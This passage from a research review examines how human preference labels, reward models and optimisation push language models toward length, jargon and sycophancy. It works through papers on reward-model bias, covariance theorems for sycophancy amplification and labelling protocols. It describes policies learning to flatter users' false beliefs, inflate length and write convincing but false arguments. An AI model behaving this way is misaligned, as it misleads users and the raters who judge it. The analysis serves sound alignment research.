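| Role of the rater | Question the vote answers | Status of the vote |
|---|---|---|
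| Extension | Which response would the designers choose? | An error, because they would choose the plain one |
| Evidence about facts | Which response is right about the shortest day? | An error, because both are right |
| Evidence about public taste | Which response do people like? | Valid, as a report of one person's taste |
| Authority | Which response should the chatbot give? | Valid, if the rater sits on a representative panel that the designers have agreed to follow |

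The developer stores the same label in all four cases. If the friendly response had said Mercury, voting for it would be a worse factual error, but the vote could still accurately reflect what the rater liked.

Real projects differ in the same way. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classifies Anthropic's early work as evidence, because it relied on crowd workers' own intuitions. A vote for a long answer that the researchers disliked would therefore have been a mistake in OpenAI's project but useful information in Anthropic's.

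Coyne recommends that developers collect separate labels for separate qualities and choose a role for each. He assigns factual accuracy to evidence and style mainly to extension, since no tone is objectively correct and designers are entitled to choose their product's tone. Lambert's defence of style suggests treating style labels as evidence too. If style matters because users enjoy it, raters' tastes are evidence about what users like. Coyne allows for this, because designers may want whatever their customers want, but the raters then have to resemble the customers.

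### Does the preferred response help?

Many raters try to pick the most useful response, and they can be wrong about which one that is, whatever their tastes. When a task has a measurable result, researchers can check by asking people which of two responses would help them more, giving them one at random, and recording how well they do.

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using plans that give step-by-step instructions for solving a problem. Language models wrote two plans for each of 150 mathematics and 150 trivia questions. Participants picked the plan they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly. They then followed a randomly chosen plan one step at a time, with a calculator or a web search and a three-minute limit. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

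A simple average would have confused good plans with plans that happened to go to skilled people. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of the items together. The probability that person $j$ answers correctly with question-and-plan combination $i$ is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)\big),$$

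where $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ the difficulty of the combination, and $\gamma_i$ how sharply the result depends on skill. A companion equation covers the time taken by people who answered correctly. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful.

The plan that most participants preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. Guessing would give 50%, and both figures have a margin of error of about eight points because there were 150 questions of each kind. The measure of helpfulness is noisy because only about seven people carried out each plan, so even a perfect judge would have scored well below 100%. But it isn't pure noise, since on the trivia questions, the plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent also worked better for people 62.7% of the time.

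People's needs differ, so participants might still have picked the plan that suited them personally. Balepur and colleagues compared people who happened to receive the plan they had chosen with people who received the other one, and found few differences in accuracy or speed. This is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on deciding which plan was better for everyone. But participants had little reason to choose carefully, because their choices didn't affect which plan they received.

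The researchers then tested which features of a plan predicted preference and which predicted success. The table shows the direction of each statistically significant effect.

| Feature of the plan | Preference, maths | Success, maths | Preference, trivia | Success, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps | Lower | – | Lower | Lower |
| More words per step | Lower | – | Lower | Lower |
| More words shared with the question | – | – | Higher | – |
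| More varied vocabulary | Lower | – | – | – |
| Easier to read | – | – | – | Lower |

Balepur and colleagues conclude that brevity and similar cues sway people without predicting what helps, but for brevity this is true only in mathematics. In trivia, shorter plans were more helpful, so participants were right to prefer them. People usually prefer longer answers, but participants preferred shorter plans, seemingly because they considered that each step is work for the person who follows it.

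Other choices were plainly mistaken. For one mathematics question, every participant preferred a neatly structured plan that led to the wrong answer over a correct plan with a redundant last step. For a trivia question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, most preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his "major films". Five people searched for the livelier phrase and landed on an irrelevant page, which would have been hard to foresee from reading the plan. Checking the plans for errors would not have identified the helpful ones either, because most of the failures the researchers examined with the least helpful plans came from people carrying out correct steps badly.

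### Programmers and their assistants

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared preference with performance in programming. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could, either alone, with a model that suggested code as they typed, or with a chatbot. The researchers measured preference by how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, rather than by votes, and also asked for a helpfulness rating out of 10. People working alone averaged 400 seconds per task.

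| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 s | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 s | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 s | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b sped people up nearly as much as GPT-3.5 did, but they liked it least. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences tracked how helpful people thought a model was, not how well people performed with it. This conclusion rests largely on CodeLlama-34b, since GPT-3.5 came first in every column. Each group had only 25 to 39 people, and chance could explain both the gap in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models and the time CodeLlama-34b saved over working alone. Among chat users, however, those with CodeLlama-34b finished tasks about 23% faster than those with CodeLlama-7b, which chance doesn't easily explain. No model significantly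 changed how many tasks people completed.

The dislike of CodeLlama-34b may have been a real preference. More than half the comments on its suggestions complained that it lacked context, for example by offering code in the wrong programming language, and its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five. These are real annoyances, even if they took up little time overall. Accepting a suggestion is also a poor measure of liking it, because programmers often accept code just to read it properly, then delete it. They kept accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, so how often they kept code matched their performance better than how often they accepted it.

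### What the test condemns and what it clears

The evidence is clearest against a confident tone that doesn't reflect how likely the answer is to be right. The problem is the mismatch, not the confidence itself, since readers in a study by Steyvers and colleagues were better at telling which answers were right when the tone matched the model's own confidence. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions still became no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace the answers they doubted.

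Length fails the test as a sign of correctness, because longer answers made the same readers more confident but no better at judging. Brevity passes the test for trivia plans, and programmers in *The RealHumanEval* asked for code without long explanations because reading them took time. None of these experiments tested whether longer answers help people who want to understand a subject, which is where Lambert's defence of detail is most plausible.

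The test hasn't yet shown whether a liking for formatting is a bias or a real preference. The less varied vocabulary that attracted people to some mathematics plans may have made the plans look structured, but Balepur and colleagues didn't compare lists with prose. Researchers could give one group a cycling route as a list and another group the same route as prose, then see which group takes fewer wrong turns.

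Warmth is harder to test. Neither experiment varied it, and a person who chats for company has no task to succeed or fail at. Some effects of a pleasant manner also appear too late for a short trial to detect, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update that its trial users had liked. Cheng and colleagues found harm from answers that users rated highly, but they studied flattery, and an answer can be warm without flattering the user.

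Researchers also have to decide what counts as being better off. Balepur and colleagues counted accuracy and speed, while a teacher might care more about what a student can do unaided a week later. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out lost skills and insecure code. Researchers can't settle that choice by experiment, and Coyne's question of who is entitled to decide applies here too. Balepur and colleagues also warn that a model trained only on task success could become paternalistic, and they suggest adapting helpful answers to the user's taste. If a user does equally well with the plain and the friendly answer about Jupiter, the model can give the one they like.

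## How do reward models learn the wrong construct and pass it on to the policy?

Training treats votes for friendly answers the same way whether developers see that preference as a bias or as a taste worth serving. The fitted reward model gives weight to any cue that helps predict raters' choices, including cues that raters don't care about. When developers then optimise the policy against that reward model, features that score well become more common, sometimes far more common than the votes would suggest.

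### How a cue gains weight

Suppose raters care only about correctness. Every pair contains one correct and one incorrect response, and raters pick the correct one 90% of the time. In 70% of pairs, the correct response is also the longer one. The longer response then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the votes, even though no rater prefers longer responses.

A reward model that recognised every correct answer would give correctness a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, and length a weight of zero. One that couldn't recognise correct answers would give length a weight of ln(0.66/0.34), about 0.66, because length would be its best predictor. Real reward models recognise some mistakes and miss others, so they give length some of the weight that correctness should get. More votes of the same kind won't fix this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that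 many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the dataset, so a surface cue can be indistinguishable from a feature that matters.

Reward models also seem to learn easy cues at the expense of harder ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and measured how closely the scores followed length among eight responses to the same prompt.

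| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70% |
| RLCD | Prompts asking a model for better or worse responses | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80% |

WebGPT's labels favoured longer responses the least, but the reward model trained on them followed length the most. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model predicted the label of each training example. Most predictions stayed close to 50%, so the model had learned little from those examples. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer response, and most of its confident mistakes were on examples where raters had preferred the shorter one. They suspect that a small set of easy examples, in which raters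 preferred the longer response, dominates training.

They also tried removing examples until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell to −0.13, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original reward model had apparently learned little apart from length, although balancing also left less training data. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

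### Do reward models exaggerate what people like?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five features common in language models' writing: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Vagueness here means touching on many points without saying anything specific about them. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, then used Reber and colleagues' double rewriting to produce two versions of each answer, one with more of the feature and one with less. The questions used for sycophancy contained an opinion, as in "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

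Three people compared the two rewrites in each pair, and the majority decided which was better. The researchers judged the vague answers themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. On average, a reward model disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The researchers call this share the miscalibration rate.

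People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 47.5%. For jargon, the models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs. They would have disagreed on about 49% if they had chosen independently at these rates, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting when people would choose the version with more jargon.

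Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. For sycophancy, people chose the agreeable version about half the time and reward models slightly less often, but they still disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. Three language models acting as judges chose the agreeable version much more often, about 75–85% of the time.

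The researchers also correlated the presence of each feature with the choices. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. They then looked for the source of the difference in 2,500 examples from Skywork. When only one response was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

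Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight patterns in their training data into strong preferences. The average correlations suggest something a little different, because they have opposite signs for reward models and people. Apart from structure, people mostly didn't favour these features even slightly, and they clearly disliked jargon and extra length.

The reward models didn't exaggerate the preference for jargon in their training data. They chose it in 47.5% of pairs, and it had won 54.4% of the time in the data. Jargon may win in ordinary pairs because technical terms often come with a more expert answer, even if nobody likes the jargon itself. When the researchers added jargon and nothing else, people rejected it, but the reward models may still have scored it as if it came with that expertise. Some of the disagreement may also reflect different tastes, because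 the people in the experiment hadn't labelled Skywork, which pools several datasets.

Some increase in a preference is inevitable when researchers count choices, so the rise in the preference for structure from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the reward models doesn't by itself show exaggeration. A reward model that learned exactly the right strength for a 65.5% preference would give the structured response a score advantage of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. In pairs that differ only in structure, it would then score the structured response higher 100% of the time. Majority voting also raises the rate. If three people each chose structure 65.5% of the time, their majority would choose it in about 73% of pairs. To measure exaggeration, researchers would need to compare the size of the score difference with the share of individual votes.

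To make the structured pairs, a model was supposed to remove structure from answers, but the instruction printed in the paper's appendix is to remove text meant to agree with the user, the same as the instruction for sycophancy. This is probably a copying mistake, since it would otherwise be hard to explain how the model produced unstructured answers.

### Retraining on counterexamples

To weaken the reward models' reliance on these features, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response and kept the original chosen response as the winner. They created 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, mixed in some ordinary pairs for the structure and jargon features, and trained the reward models further on this data.

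Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for the change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
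| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Jargon and vagueness account for nearly all of the improvement, and the human standard for vagueness was the researchers' own judgment. The changes for the other three features could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases in miscalibration to overcorrection, because the reward models had favored structure only as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less than people did. The losing response in the new pairs always contains the feature, so training on them teaches a reward model to penalize the feature everywhere, including where people want it.

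When the researchers combined the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models' rate for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Their rate for length fell to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. The researchers didn't train a policy on any of the corrected reward models.

Newer reward models can also be biased against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to almost three times that length. An older model was much better at choosing the correct answer when it was padded, but several newer models were worse and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove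 the preference for long responses.

All five models still scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure", although the hedged version is less misleading. When the researchers hedged the correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

### From a small gap to a large change

A reward model's bias matters to users only once developers optimise something against it. Shapira and colleagues study this step with a formula for the policy that ideal training would produce. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, let $r(x,y)$ be the reward, and let $\beta$ be the strength of optimisation. (Many other papers use $\beta$ for the opposite, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.) The policy with the best trade-off between reward and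 drift is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big].$$

Training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Now let $g$ be 1 if a response has some trait, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. Their covariance theorem gives the change in how often the trait occurs:

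$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

The covariance is positive when responses with the trait have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than responses without it. The trait then becomes more common, whether it causes the high scores or is only correlated with their cause. The theorem applies equally to agreement, length, jargon, and the convincing but false arguments that Wen and colleagues' policies learned to write.

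Suppose raters compare mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it, and choose the agreeing response 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses then score ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405, higher than correcting ones. To keep the example simple, suppose also that all agreeing responses have the same score, that all correcting responses have the same score, and that the starting policy agrees in 30% of its responses. After optimisation, it agrees with probability

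$$\frac{0.3\times1.5^{\beta}}{0.3\times1.5^{\beta}+0.7}.$$

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 30.0% |
| 1 | 39.1% |
| 2 | 49.1% |
| 5 | 76.5% |
| 10 | 96.1% |

Raters preferred the correction in two out of five pairs, but at β = 5 the policy corrects the user less than a quarter of the time. The reward model here matches the votes exactly, so optimisation alone causes the drop.

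The result also depends on how often the starting policy agrees with the false belief. If it did so only 1% of the time, the rate at β = 5 would still be only about 7%. A model that already gets the facts right almost every time therefore has little sycophancy to amplify.

Multiplying every score by five has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 5. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce very different policies. A test that checks only whether a reward model picks the right response can't detect the difference.

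Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N responses from a policy and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance theorem for this method, called best-of-N. In the example, an agreeing response wins whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens 76% of the time with four responses and 94% with eight. Because best-of-N depends only on how the responses rank, these figures would be the same if raters had chosen agreement only 51% of the time.

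### Which votes favour agreement?

When optimisation is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends on the sign of the mean reward gap, $\Delta$, the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. If the starting policy agrees with probability $p$, agreement changes by approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$. In the example, this approximation gives an increase of 8.5 points at β = 1, close to the exact 9.1.

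To connect the gap to raters' choices, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair statistic:

$$B=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing response and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the starting policy. $B$ is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data to learn them exactly, $B$ equals the mean reward gap between the two responses, so weak optimisation increases sycophancy when $B$ is positive and reduces it when $B$ is negative.

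It might seem that $B$ must be positive whenever raters usually prefer agreement, but it can be negative because log-odds give a lot of weight to lopsided contests. Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections. The tenth kind of correction is so clear that it beats agreement 99% of the time. Agreement still wins 54.1% of all mixed pairs, but

$$B = 0.9\times0.405+0.1\times(-4.595)\approx-0.095.$$

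Optimisation now makes the policy less sycophantic. At β = 1, agreement falls from 30% to about 4%, because the policy learns to write the clear corrections.

In Shapira and colleagues' proof, the agreeing responses have the lopsided losses. Most of them do well, but a few are so bad that they almost always lose. With the same numbers, $B$ is again −0.095, but agreement falls only under very weak optimisation. At β = 1 it rises to about 37%, because the policy drops those few responses and produces more of the other agreeing ones. The average gap can therefore give the wrong direction for the change in agreement once optimisation is strong enough for the best responses in each group to dominate.

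Real votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which $B$ is positive but the mean reward gap is negative. They also prove a limit on how far the two can diverge. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs, both the true ones and the reward model's, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's average error on those pairs is $\varepsilon$, then

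$$\Delta \geq B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the correction is about 0.22. A uniform 60% preference for agreement ($B$ = 0.405) would still guarantee a positive gap, but a 55% preference ($B$ = 0.20) would not.

### How often do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they told a language model to support the user in 64 responses and to put accuracy first in another 64. They compared the average scores the reward models gave the two groups.

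On roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average score than responses that corrected it. These scores would reward a policy for repeating the mistake. The share of such prompts was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

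Some of these gaps may come from style, because the instruction to support the user can also make the tone more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. The prompts are also imperfect. In one of three examples the researchers sampled at random, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is little false belief to correct.

The researchers then tested whether the gaps predicted the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by which group of responses had scored higher, then applied best-of-N to a different policy. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This shows that the gaps carry over from one policy's responses to another's. But the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to pick the winners, so they could expect the gaps to predict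 the results to some extent. The policy was also more sycophantic with reinforcement learning than without it, but comparing a single pair of models can't show that the reward gap was the cause.

None of these tests used raters' votes, so they support only the link from reward gaps to behaviour. The link from votes to reward gaps is supported by the mathematics.

### How much of the reward gain came from length?

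In 2023, Singhal and colleagues traced another cue, response length, from the reward model to the policy. After reinforcement learning, their seven-billion-parameter policies wrote longer responses and earned higher rewards. The researchers sorted responses from before and after training into groups by length, each spanning 20 tokens. Length can't explain an increase in reward within a group, so they averaged these increases and divided by the total gain to find the share that didn't come from longer responses.

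They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target. The table shows how often language models imitating human raters preferred each trained policy's responses to those of the model it started from.

| Dataset | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
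|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is imprecise because responses from before and after training rarely had similar lengths. When the researchers penalised drift more heavily, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15.1%. The high share for Stack may be partly due to a length limit, since the starting policy's responses were already close to it.

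The win rates are harder to interpret, because a preference for length among the simulated raters could explain only part of them. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as the one trained on the learned reward, and did almost as well. Taking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Training for length must therefore have improved something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drift pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers instead of repetition.

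These are small, old models, but length still grows under optimisation in newer ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average response of Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A modified reward produced comparable or better scores with almost no extra length, so the additional text wasn't necessary for the improvement. Even reward models designed to ignore length don't fully ignore it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), scores from the reward model least affected by length still had a correlation of 0.468 with length.

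### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that would stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy. When the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every response that agrees with it:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\mid\text{corrects}\big]}\right\}.$$

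In the 60% example, the penalty is 0.405 at every strength of optimisation. This exactly cancels the reward gap, so the policy still agrees 30% of the time. Where the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training. It doesn't remove the starting policy's existing sycophancy.

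Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This would keep sycophancy steady on average, though it could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

They did not test either version. Both require the developer to know when a user's belief is false, which raters often couldn't check. Both also require a program that detects agreement, and a policy could learn to endorse a belief in ways the program misses, such as presenting only the facts that support it.

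Even a reliable penalty can shift the problem to another cue. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small Llama model, its responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

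## Which labelling protocols make raters rely less on surface cues?

Penalties and retrained reward models don't change the labels themselves. To do that, developers can change what raters record, which responses they compare, what help they get, and when they give their verdict. These changes address different causes of reliance on surface cues, so a protocol that stops raters from rushing may not help those who are careful and confident but still wrong.

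### Agreement is easy to raise

Researchers often compare protocols by how well raters agree, but agreement can rise without raters judging any better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five raters compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The raw votes had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then filtered the votes without changing any. Keeping only the three most similar votes on each pair, and dropping pairs where even those were more than two points apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

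The filter makes sense if outlying votes are mostly careless, but it can also discard an informed vote. Suppose five raters compare the two answers about the shortest day. Four trust the confident answer and rate Mercury 2 points higher, while the fifth looks it up and rates Jupiter 3 points higher. The filter keeps three of the four matching votes and discards the only informed one. To test whether a protocol makes labels more accurate, researchers need pairs whose right answer they already know.

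### Separate questions and marked errors

Raters who give a single verdict on a long answer must decide for themselves what counts, so they can easily answer an easier question instead. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked three narrower questions. Raters read a question, some passages containing the relevant facts, and one response. They marked any words that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any that were false or unsupported by the passages. They also noted whether the response left anything out and, if so, marked the sentences in the passages containing the missing information.

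For comparison, the same group of workers judged pairs drawn from four responses to each question. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, although the error-marking task covered one response instead of four.

Workers agreed more about each type of error than about which response was better, though they seldom marked exactly the same words. The error labels were also easier for reward models to learn. A model trained on completeness labels predicted which of two responses was more complete with 70.9% accuracy, while one trained on overall preferences predicted those preferences with 57.2% accuracy. Both results are gains in consistency, because the standard was the workers' own labels rather than independently verified answers.

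Wu and colleagues then trained one policy on marked errors and another on preferences, and the same workers judged the results on 200 questions. The first policy made fewer factual and relevance errors. Its answers were more complete than the other policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Workers preferred it overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The policy trained on preferences wrote more irrelevant and repetitive text than the model it started from, even though workers were supposed to weigh every error they could find when they compared responses.

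Separate labels also force developers to decide how much weight to give each quality. When the researchers left out the reward for relevance, average output length rose from 102 to 179 tokens, because the policy made its outputs more complete by copying large parts of the passages. With a single overall label, raters weigh the qualities themselves, and nobody records how they do it.

The main objection to separate ratings is that an overall impression can affect them too. Hosking and colleagues' raters filled in a checklist of errors and still missed most of the factual errors in assertive responses. Wu's workers had the passages and had to point to the faulty words, which may have made them rely less on tone, but the experiment didn't vary tone. Developers could also have a different rater judge each quality, so that an impression of clarity couldn't carry over into the accuracy score, but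 the person judging accuracy could still be influenced by how confident the answer sounded.

### Written reasons

Asking raters to explain their votes should discourage satisficing, since a rater who hasn't read the responses will struggle to say what is wrong with them. Wang and colleagues collected a justification with every vote. They gave little guidance on how to write one, and the justifications averaged about four sentences. Nearly all mentioned both responses, which suggests that raters did compare them.

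A language model classified what the raters' written justifications discussed. It found helpfulness in 77.5%, correctness in 61.4% and length in 23.6%, but stylistic qualities like friendliness or persuasiveness in only 5.9%. Just 0.3% mentioned an authoritative tone. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance. This is weak evidence, because a rater persuaded by an answer's tone will write that the answer is accurate.

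As in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the guidelines allowed raters to prefer a response for its good formatting, and one model justification favours a response for its "style and formatting". A justification can show whether a rater followed such a rule, but not whether the rule was good.

The researchers also tested whether reward models learn more from the reasons than from the votes. They trained a model to compare two responses in writing before naming a winner, using raters' justifications as examples. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. Most of the gap was on mathematics and coding, where the task is to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Both models learned from votes by people who had written reasons, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing reasons helps raters. Testing that would require a group of raters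 who voted on the same pairs without explaining themselves.

### Ties and "cannot judge"

Raters who see no difference between two responses but have to choose one may fall back on a surface cue such as length. Suppose no rater prefers either response, but 60% pick the longer one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes would show a preference for length that the raters don't have. If they could record a tie instead, and the developer counted each tie as half a win for each response, that apparent preference would disappear.

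Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to stop raters "sitting on the fence" and make them look harder for differences. Some raters still wrote that the responses were equal. The forced choice did pick up something the five-point scale had missed, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had an overall winner. This may have been a real difference in quality, but raters could also have reached the same winner by applying the guidelines' tiebreakers, such as choosing the shorter response.

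A tie means the rater has compared the responses and finds them equally good, whereas "Cannot judge" means the rater doesn't know which is better, and developers should treat it as missing data. Wang and colleagues let raters skip tasks they couldn't rate effectively, and offered "Neither response is valid" for when both responses were hopeless. "Neither response is valid" doesn't help a rater who suspects that one of two polished answers is right but can't tell which.

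A "cannot judge" option could make raters rely less on length, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose raters can check 60% of pairs and choose the correct response in those, which is the longer one half the time. In the 40% they can't check, they choose the longer response 80% of the time. The longer response then wins 62% of all votes. If raters abstain whenever they can't check, it wins 50% of the votes cast. If they recognise only half of those cases and vote as before in the rest, it wins 57.5%.

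The value of the option to abstain therefore depends on whether raters recognize when they don't know the answer. Unaided participants in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* were unsure of their guesses and might have abstained, but those misled by a model's explanation probably would not have. Abstentions also remove the hardest questions from the data, where developers most need human judgment.

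### Matched pairs and independent raters

If both responses have the same length and layout, raters can't use either feature to choose between them. Developers can set a word limit, strip the formatting before display, or select pairs that already match. A reward model then can't learn from the votes to favour longer responses.

Balancing makes the longer response right as often as it is wrong. This stops a reward model from using length as a stand-in for correctness when raters care only about correctness. Matching also works when raters like length for its own sake, but balancing doesn't, because those raters will still vote for longer responses.

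When Hu and colleagues matched answer lengths, detailed answers lost about half of their advantage over concise ones for one model but much less of it for two others. This result shows a change in votes, not a gain in accuracy. It also suggests how much length matching can leave unchanged, since an answer of any length can have a confident tone or an invented statistic. A reward model trained only on matched pairs learns nothing about how long an answer should be, so the policy may drift towards answers that are too long or too short. If people really want detail, matched pairs can't record that preference. Developers could match some pairs to learn about correctness and leave others unmatched to learn about length.

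To reduce raters' bias towards their own opinions, a protocol can have someone other than the prompt's author judge the responses. The case for this rests on an untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. A small observation in OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) points the same way. Contractors rated several critiques of a program, including one based on their own notes, and typically rated that one more highly than independent raters did. However, they were judging their own text, not answers to their own questions. A drawback of using independent raters is that they must guess what the prompt's author wanted.

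### Critiques written by a language model

The protocols described so far change what raters record or compare, but a rater who can't find an error still can't report it. One remedy is to have a language model point out possible errors for the rater to check. This helps only if checking a suggested error is easier than finding one unaided.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of a particular aspect of a long text. Some summaries came from a model and some from people. Others were deliberately misleading, and their writers recorded the flaw they had planted. Raters listed every fault they could find, either alone or with eight model-written critiques that they could accept, edit or ignore.

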